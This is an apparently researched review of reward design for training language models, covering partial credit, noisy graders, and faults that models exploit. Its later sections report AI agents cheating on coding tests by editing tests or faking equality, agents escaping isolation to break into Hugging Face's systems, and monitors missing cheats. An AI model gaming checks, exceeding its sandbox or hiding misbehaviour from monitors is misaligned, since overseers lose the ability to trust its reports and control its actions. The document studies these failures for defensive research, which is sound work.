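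*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises the filter because, with the same group size for every prompt, it tends to discard the hardest and easiest prompts, so training concentrates on those of middling difficulty. The paper instead varies how many answers the model writes to each prompt. When every answer in a group is wrong, *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) proposes replacing one with a correct answer the model gave earlier. This helps only if the model has solved the problem before.

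*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that, with groups of eight, filtering hindered further improvement once accuracy had peaked. However, the filter it describes can remove the correct answers from a group and keep the inferior ones, whereas Yu and colleagues' rule keeps or discards whole groups. The result is therefore weak evidence against their rule.

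### Partial credit for one constraint out of two

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of separate against all-or-nothing rewards in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to follow two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. Every prompt in a dataset had the same pair of constraints, and the pair varied between datasets. One version of the training gave a reward of 0.5 for each constraint met, while the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

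When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one. In such cases, the model could learn both with all-or-nothing reward. When the model started out about equally good at the two constraints, both kinds of reward tended to work well.

Shang and colleagues' theory explains why partial credit can hold a model back. Suppose a model gives a fully correct answer 1% of the time, a half-correct one 20% of the time and a useless one otherwise. In a simplified version of training, each answer has a score that determines its probability. The score grows at a rate equal to the answer's current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average reward.

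| Reward for a half-correct answer | Average reward | Growth of the fully correct answer's score | Growth of the half-correct answer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.0089 | 0.078 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | −0.002 |

With partial credit, the half-correct answer's score grows almost nine times as fast as the fully correct one's because the model gives that answer more often. As the half-correct answer takes over, the model gives the higher-reward answer less often, so training has fewer chances to reinforce it. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the fully correct answer is rare enough at the start.

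The proof assumes a single prompt, exact calculation of the average effect of each update, and answers that have nothing in common. If half-correct and fully correct answers share features, learning to give half-correct answers can also make fully correct ones more likely. If their features conflict, the model may never reach the fully correct answer. This resembles the difference between complements and substitutes, but here it affects what the model learns rather than how burdensome effort is.

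In one counterexample, the model initially met one of two constraints much more often than the other, yet it quickly learned both with partial credit and failed to learn under all-or-nothing reward. Starting success rates therefore don't fully predict which reward will work.

Shang and colleagues' advice differs from that of Wang and colleagues because the two groups studied different problems. Wang and colleagues looked for the reward that produces the best final mixture of answers when a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Their theory gives the full reward to any answer better than the model's average, which for a weak model includes a half-correct answer. Shang and colleagues studied how long training takes to reach the best answer. A reward can be a poor choice for reaching full success even if it works well for a modest improvement.

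Partial credit does more obvious harm when a model can earn it without making progress. In *Agnostics* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model learned to write Lua programs. It earned 1 if a program passed every test and 0.2 if it ran without an error but gave a wrong result. A program must run to pass the tests, but a trivial program that runs earns the same 0.2 as one that is nearly right. During training, the partial reward rose faster than the full one. The model often wrote what it called a "draft", a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed value such as 0. After training, it scored below a comparison model from the same project on two sets of Lua problems.

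*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) tries to tie partial credit more closely to progress. It identifies the intermediate points in a worked solution and rewards each part of the model's reasoning for reaching further points. If the reward were a simple count of points, an answer that completed many steps and then failed could earn more than one that succeeded by a shortcut. The method therefore gives full credit for any point that later progress has made unnecessary, so reaching the goal counts as having reached every point. The behaviour that earns the most reward is the same as under all-or-nothing reward.

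### Rewarding the easy task only after the hard one

A developer can also keep a separate reward for the hard task and make the easy task's reward depend on success at the hard one. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GDPO* on mathematics problems with a limit on answer length. Correctness and brevity compete because a model often solves a difficult problem by writing out a long chain of reasoning. Brevity is the easier task because any answer, right or wrong, can be short.

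Liu and colleagues began with a flaw in how GRPO handles several rewards. Suppose a group has two answers, and each can earn one point for each of two tasks. If one answer earns 0 and the other earns 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer earns 2 instead, the advantages are the same, so GRPO reinforces completing both tasks no more than completing one. Their method, GDPO, calculates an advantage for each reward separately and adds them up, which gives an answer that completes both tasks an advantage of 1.41 in this example.

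Calculating advantages separately for each reward doesn't always add information. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three answers each earn one point, two of them on the first task and the third on the second, and state that GDPO would still give nonzero advantages. It does for each reward on its own, but with equal weights the two sets of advantages are opposites and add up to zero.

In the mathematics experiment, DeepSeek-R1-7B wrote 16 answers to each problem. It earned one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (the short pieces of text a language model processes). It quickly learned to write short answers, and its accuracy dropped early in training. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often answers exceeded the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly changed the balance between accuracy and length on the hardest problems.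 Liu and colleagues then gave the point for length only if the answer was correct.

| Reward for a short answer | Method | Accuracy on AIME 2024 | Answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Whether or not it is correct | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Whether or not it is correct | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only if it is correct | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
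| Only if it is correct | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO, the condition turned a loss of accuracy into a gain, and most answers still met the limit. The benefit was mostly on AIME, since the condition changed GDPO's accuracy by only −0.4 to 1.9 points on the other four problem sets. With ordinary GRPO, the condition lowered accuracy by about one point on three of those four sets and left it unchanged on the fourth. The benefit of making one reward depend on another therefore seems to vary with how the training method combines the rewards.

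This reward is only partly all-or-nothing, because a correct but long answer still earns one point instead of none. It suits a developer who wants correct answers above all and short ones if possible. It also preserves more of the training signal than an all-or-nothing rule would, because the model can learn to answer correctly before it learns to answer briefly.

### Rubrics with vetoes

Many tasks have no single test, so developers score answers against a list of criteria called a rubric, often using another language model. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) argues that a rubric is especially useful early in training. Most answers are imperfect at that stage, and a rubric can rank bad, partial and nearly complete answers that would all fail a single test.

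A weighted sum of criteria can rank a worse answer above a better one. Suppose a rubric for a lift repair report gives 0.4 for identifying the right fault and 0.2 each for listing the parts, recording the date and writing clearly. A report that gets the fault wrong but meets the other three criteria earns 0.6, while one that only identifies the right fault earns 0.4. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prevents this by marking some criteria as essential. An answer gets no reward if it scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or if it only partly satisfies two or more of them. Otherwise it earns the weighted sum. If identifying the right fault is essential, the first report earns nothing and the second still earns 0.4.

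Other projects veto answers that do something prohibited. In *CARE* (2026), an answer loses its entire reward if it violates any of the criteria added to prevent gaming, and the paper cites earlier work in which similar vetoes were effective. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns questions about images, gives partial credit for each desirable feature and cancels that credit if the answer falls into a listed pitfall. The penalty is narrower in *RUBAS* (2026), a rubric for the safety of AI agents. An answer that breaks a strict rule gets a penalty score on the dimension that contains the rule, but its scores on the other dimensions still count.

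A veto can leave groups without a training signal again. If the model identifies the right fault only 5% of the time, every answer is vetoed in 66% of groups of eight. Under the plain weighted sum, those groups would at least have taught the model to list the parts and record the date. That is useful if those habits help the model find faults, but not if they just make a wrong report look better.

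*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups criteria by phase of the task and gives a separate reward for each phase, but only when the answer satisfies all of that phase's criteria. The paper traces a failure in training to the fixed reward that ordinary rubrics give for each criterion, which lets a model meet the easy ones and skip the one that matters. Suppose a phase has three criteria and the results are independent. If the model meets each of the other two 90% of the time, meeting the third raises its chance of the reward by 81 percentage points. If it meets each of them only 30% of the time, meeting the third adds just 9 points. The model therefore gains most by finishing a phase that it has nearly mastered.

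None of these experiments compares all-or-nothing, index-threshold and separate rewards while varying how interdependent the tasks are. Shang and colleagues compared two of the three, but with two equally weighted pass/fail constraints, an index threshold can only require one success or both, so it can't differ much from the other rules. A fuller test would need more tasks or graded scores, as well as some pairs of tasks where learning one helps with the other and some where it interferes.

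### Graders that make random mistakes

Graders can also reject correct answers or accept wrong ones, and these two errors have different causes. A rule that compares an answer with a stored solution may reject "0.5" because the solution is written as "1/2". A language model grader is more likely to accept a wrong answer that sounds convincing. On one set of mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker failed 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones. A language model wrongly failed 16.2% and wrongly passed 33.6%.

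If mistakes are random, the average signal shrinks in proportion to

$$J = 1 - (\text{false-pass rate}) - (\text{false-fail rate})$$

The two graders above have *J* values of 0.90 and 0.50. As long as *J* is positive, better answers earn more on average, so random mistakes should mainly slow learning. When *J* is zero, the reward contains no information, and when it is negative, the reward favours wrong answers. This calculation is exact when the method subtracts the group's average reward. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes the scale further.

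The formula treats the two kinds of error alike, but false passes did more damage in two experiments that compared them. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model under each kind of error and averaged its results over six benchmarks. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) used Python programming tasks, and Gupta and Joshi report its results for a *J* of 0.3.

| Experiment | Errors in the grader | Score with a perfect grader | Score with errors |
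|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 10% false fails | 48.4 | 47.8 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 10% false passes | 48.4 | 46.8 |
| *Rate or Fate?* | mostly false fails | 20.8 | 16.0 |
| *Rate or Fate?* | mostly false passes | 20.8 | 14.6 |

The five-subtask example suggests one reason. With all-or-nothing reward, only 3% of answers should pass. If the grader wrongly fails 10% of those, the model has slightly fewer successes to learn from, but all of them are genuine. If it wrongly passes 10% of the failures, only 24% of the passes are genuine. These false passes also reduce the share of groups without any pass from 78% to 33%, so training appears to have more signal, but most of the increase is noise.

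Checking each subtask separately reduces this problem. If the grader wrongly passes 10% of failed subtasks, independently, 62% of the answers that pass all five checks are correct on all five subtasks. An answer with several failed subtasks passes only if the grader makes a mistake on each one. All-or-nothing pay protected the principal against an inspector's independent mistakes in the same way, and in both cases the protection disappears if one mistake can pass every subtask. The noisy-grader experiments gave one verdict per answer or per test program, so they do not measure how much separate checking helps in training.

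*Rubric-Grounded RL* notes that under partial credit, independent grading errors average out over a rubric with many criteria, so a longer list makes the total score more reliable. Under all-or-nothing reward, wrongful failures accumulate instead, as they did for the agent with a list of ten tasks.

Researchers disagree about how much random error in rewards is tolerable. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the reward was reversed for 40% of questions, and a Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors. A Llama model collapsed when the reward was reversed for 30% of questions.

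How errors are distributed also matters. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models to write code and flipped the results of individual tests, whole answers or whole groups of answers. Gupta and Joshi report that flipping up to 15% of groups kept the best score within 2 points of that from error-free training, but flipping 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One plausible explanation is that flipping 10% of answers affects 57% of groups of eight, whereas flipping 10% of groups affects only those groups.

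*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of error. Wrong reference solutions for 20–30% of problems reduced accuracy, and wrong solutions for every problem lowered AIME scores by 11.4 points. The most optimistic earlier results seem partly mistaken. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) explains that researchers had created wrong solutions from answers their grader rejected, but some of those answers were correct. Gupta and Joshi put the share of correct answers at 16.4% in one such set.

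A wrong reference solution also differs from a random flip because it rewards the same wrong answer every time. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct solutions with each model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models improved on new problems even when almost all the solutions were wrong. Llama models tended to earn high rewards in training but did worse on new problems, which suggests they had learned the wrong answers.

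Developers who know a grader's error rates can correct for them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) subtract the false-pass rate from the recorded reward and divide by *J*. With 10% false passes and 20% false fails, a recorded pass counts as 1.29 and a recorded failure as −0.14, which makes the reward correct on average. GRPO's own calculation would cancel this adjustment, so they replace it with the corrected values. A second version needs only the false-fail rate, which they estimate by having a small language model recheck some rejected answers.

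They also tested a grader that passed 20% of wrong answers and failed either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on how the answer was written. Training with this grader and no correction lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on six mathematics tests from 20.3% to 17.6%. With the two corrections, the model reached 31.2% and 31.9%.

### Mistakes a model can learn to trigger

The error rate is a poor guide when the model can influence the errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimal numbers. Because they knew the correct answer to every problem, they could add specific faults to the grader and measure true accuracy throughout training.

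| Fault in the grader | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| Random false passes or false fails | Learning was slower but mostly reached a similar level |
| Failed correct answers in a certain format | The model dropped the format and then learned normally |
| Passed answers close to the correct number | Accuracy stopped improving too early |
| Passed any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stopped improving too early |
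| Passed any answer containing "python" | Accuracy collapsed |

False fails did little lasting harm, even when they were systematic, because the model could avoid whatever triggered them and still give correct answers. False passes gave it an easier way to earn the reward than solving the problem. When the grader accepted near misses, by about step 50 of training almost every wrong answer passed. Nearly all the answers in a group then earned the same reward, so the model had nothing left to learn from. A lenient grader can cause the same loss of signal as an all-or-nothing test that is too hard.

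The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. A model that begins with "Certainly" can still do the sum properly, and Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect grader. With "python", the model learned to write something that looked like a program and then state an arbitrary number as its result, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. Very few answers triggered the fault at the start, so a developer who checked a sample of early answers could easily have missed it.

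Egashira and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues of a related problem, in which language models over-optimise learned rewards. These rewards give a continuous score instead of a pass or fail.

Some false passes are too specific to carry over to other tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines a set of programming tests that developers use for training, and cites an audit of two such sets in which the tests for 25–28.5% of tasks accepted at least one wrong program. Each fault rewards a particular wrong program on a particular task every time the model writes it. Gupta and Joshi report that these faults raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on held-out problems essentially unchanged.

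The difference is probably that a wrong program for one task is no use for another, whereas a word such as "python" worked on every arithmetic problem. Similarly, requiring several subtasks to pass adds protection when each subtask's test has its own weakness, because a model has to find all of the weaknesses to earn the reward without doing the work. The requirement adds no protection if a single phrase satisfies the grader on every subtask.

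## Gaming of pass marks by AI agents in tests and in use

Egashira and colleagues knew the faults in their grader because they had put them there. The graders that companies use to test finished coding agents also have faults, but someone has to find them. Many of these graders give all-or-nothing rewards. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, an agent receives the description of a real software problem and the code as it stood before the repair. The agent's change passes only if it satisfies every test on a list the agent cannot see, so one bad test is enough to fail a good repair.

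### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers remove faulty tasks from an older set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faults remained. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%), including 49 whose tests required the repair to be written in one particular way and another 26 whose tests checked for features missing from the task description.

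The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because o3, one of its reasoning models, did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Tasks whose tests reject correct work are very likely to end up in such a sample, so the audit shows only that at least 16.4% of the full set of 500 tasks are faulty. It is also a poor way to find tests that accept bad work, because models usually pass those tasks, which keeps them out of the sample.

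A graded score would have reduced the effect of some of these faults. In one task, the description covers one of three related bugs, but the tests cover all three. An agent that repairs only the described bug fails, whereas a score based on the share of tests passed could give it partial credit. In another task, the tests load a function by a name that the description never mentions. If the agent chooses a different name, the test file does not run, so a correct repair gets no credit from that file with either a pass mark or a graded score.

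A model can still pass a faulty task if its training data included the original repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a setting that the task description left out, and the model recalled that setting from the published software in its written reasoning.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer set with longer tasks, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and only those received a detailed review. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the set), and human engineers found 249 (34.1%). Neither figure includes any broken tasks that the filter missed.

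This audit also looked for tests that let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers named this the most common fault in 9.4% of the set, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile reached 80.3%. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, at least 7.7 points of that score came from broken tasks. The engineers' count of broken tasks raises that minimum to 14.4 points. Lenient tests probably cannot explain all of these passes, so models may also have guessed unstated requirements or seen the fixes before.

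### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

When a test rejects correct work, an agent can pass only by guessing what the test accepts or by gaming it. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) used this to measure how often agents cheat. They changed the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told the agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong, so an agent that passed had almost certainly cheated.

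In the one-off version, Zhong and colleagues changed the expected answer in a single test. In the conflicting version, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They did this with 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 smaller problems from LiveCodeBench. The agents could read the tests and submit up to ten times, and after each attempt they learned which tests had failed.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, and o3 on 49%. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

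Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. GPT-5, for example, wrote an object that counted as equal to any piece of text and that therefore matched two contradictory answers.

Agents cheated more on tasks that were easy in their original form. This fits the earlier faking calculation, in which the last missing pass is worth the whole reward, because an agent that has done the rest of an easy task needs only that pass. Zhong and colleagues suggest instead that an agent may need time to understand complicated code even to cheat.

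*ImpossibleBench* has no version with a graded score, so it cannot show whether the pass mark causes the cheating. If the score were the share of tests passed, an honest agent that failed one test in ten would have 90% of the credit and could gain only another 10% by cheating. But the experiment did not train the agents, so they were acting on habits they already had. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time whether or not the prompt asked them to pass all the tests.

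There is less evidence from everyday use. Zhong and colleagues quote a developer who complained that a coding assistant had deleted a test file instead of fixing the bug. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports explicit reward hacking by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, but again on benchmark tasks.

### One model, three estimates of ability

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what an agent can do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software. Its time horizon estimate for the model depended almost entirely on how it counted the cheating.

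| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR's standard method is to count a cheat as a failure, which treats the model as unable to do the task honestly, whereas counting it as a success treats the model as able to. Leaving the cheats out avoids both assumptions but left METR without data for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The lowest figure is probably the most useful for a customer who would reject cheated work, provided that METR caught most of the cheating.

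Based on other test scores and the long-term trend, METR believed that the model was not far ahead of its leading competitors. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR states that this review did not change its conclusions.

### Gaming without a pass mark

Some gaming clearly does not need a threshold. The boat-racing system described earlier, for example, had no pass mark to reach.

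METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 hacked its reward in 0.7% of attempts on HCAST and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually did so in every attempt. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the entire scoring function, but the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different agent software. Zhong and colleagues mention that models tampered with the clock to trick the scoring on RE-Bench. If a score depends on speed, a false clock raises it whether or not there is a pass mark.

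An agent can raise its score by looking up the answer under any scoring rule. NIST, the US standards agency, describes an evaluation by Scale AI in which models searched the internet for answers to benchmark questions. Performance fell by about 15% when the evaluators blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosted many of the benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, agents found information about later versions of the code in the code's recorded history. A copied repair that passes every test would earn full marks under partial credit as well as under a pass mark.

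To measure how much a pass mark adds to cheating, researchers would have to give agents the same tasks and the same opportunities to cheat under a pass mark and under a graded score. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) makes part of this comparison, using models trained on programming tasks with a reward either for passing every test or for the share of tests passed. Models trained with the graded reward learned faster early on. By the end, they did slightly better than the others when given one attempt at a task and worse when given many. These results cover how many tasks the models solved, not how often they cheated, but the same design could measure both.

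### Agents that studied the scorer

During internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) links the behaviour to tasks that agents could not solve and rarely abandoned. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission.

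In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many agents already had an answer that would match the stored one, but the published description of the test had led them to expect that the scorer would also check whether they had found it in the intended way. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and were not paid.

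The agents therefore expected an all-or-nothing rule with two conditions. Under this rule, an answer found by a shortcut earns no credit unless the agent also disguises the shortcut, so information about the scorer is valuable. If the answer alone had earned half the credit, the agents would still have gained from disguising the shortcut, but less. Nobody ran a comparison with a graded score, so the incident cannot show how much the expected rule mattered.

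The agents' own rewards also do not fully explain their behavior. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information that might help others cheat. The effort was useless even to those who hoped to gain from it, because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the answer. In Ederer and colleagues' model of strategic opacity, hiding part of the incentive scheme can reduce gaming, but the agent in the model cannot discover the hidden part. The AI agents could investigate what they did not know about the scorer.

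Training may be part of the cause. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files or scoring code became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible. One agent had to recreate a software package but copied the original instead and received a high reward. OpenAI thinks that reinforcing such behaviour may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques in the cybersecurity tests. This is plausible and fits the experiments in which models learned to exploit a faulty grader. But OpenAI's evidence is a trend within a training run, with no comparison to a model that was never rewarded for cheating.

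### Instructions and a way to give up

Zhong and colleagues tested several remedies on their impossible tasks, and the effects varied widely between models.

| Remedy | Conflicting tasks from | Model | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions | LiveCodeBench | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Strict instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
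| Strict instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and call for a human | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call for a human | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| No repeated submissions | SWE-bench | average of all models | 38% | 33% |

The looser prompts told agents not to modify the tests. The strictest one also told them to look for flawed tests, stop if they found one and explain the problem. With the option to stop, the attempt ended as soon as an agent reported an error in the task. This option lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks only slightly. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 than on the OpenAI models.

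Simply asking a model not to cheat may achieve little. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes figures for a task on which a model hacked its reward 80% of the time. The rate was still 80% when the prompt added "Please do not cheat", 70% when it asked the model not to reward hack, and 95% when it asked the model to use only the methods that the task's designer probably intended. The contrast with GPT-5's fall from 92% to 1% suggests that an agent needs to know what to do instead of cheating, although the tasks differed as well as the wording.

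Instructions and surrounding software also made a large difference in a test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident. The test measured how likely a model was to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT normally uses.

### Hidden tests and monitors

Hiding the tests in *ImpossibleBench* reduced successful cheating to almost nothing, and most of the remaining passes seemed to come from agents trying to allow for unexpected tests. But hiding them also meant that agents solved fewer of the original tasks. Letting agents read but not edit the tests restored their performance on those tasks. Read-only access was especially effective against cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it did not stop agents from writing code that recognised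 a particular test and returned the expected answer.

Hidden tests also have to stay unknown to the agent. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol using intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. SWE-bench Verified also hides its tests, but that does not help when an agent can find the original fix.

Another approach is to look for signs of cheating after agents attempt the task. Zhong and colleagues had Claude models read records of successful cheats. The models caught 86–89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench problems, but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. In one case, an agent broke the instructions to satisfy a test, and the monitor accepted its claim that the change preserved compatibility with older software. *EvilGenie* found that a language model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and that adding tests the agent had not seen barely improved detection.

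### What stopping should earn

Suppose a developer trains an agent with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else, including a cheat that a monitor catches. If the monitor catches 65% of cheats, a cheat that would otherwise pass gets an average reward of 0.35. Honest work on an impossible task gets no reward, so training favours cheating on such tasks unless the monitor catches every cheat.

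A reward for stopping could change this, but it would have to exceed 0.35. An agent that earned 0.4 for stopping on any task would do better to give up on every solvable task where its chance of honest success was below 40%. Better detection would lower the reward needed. With a monitor that caught 95% of cheats, a reward just above 0.05 would be enough, and the agent would give up on far fewer solvable tasks.

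The developer could avoid this trade-off by limiting the reward for stopping to tasks that are broken. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward models for correctly identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely, but has not published a measured effect on cheating. Deliberately impossible tasks like those in *ImpossibleBench* could provide known broken examples for training. Broken tasks that nobody has noticed are harder to handle, and OpenAI's audits found many of them in sets that developers had used for months. On those tasks, the grader would give full marks to an agent that found a way around the test and none to one that correctly stopped.

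Rewards that reduce visible cheating may also teach a model to hide it. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open, because this suggested that OpenAI could detect more serious problems. METR warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying if it had learned to evade detection. Ruling this out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, so METR could not do it by testing a finished model from outside.
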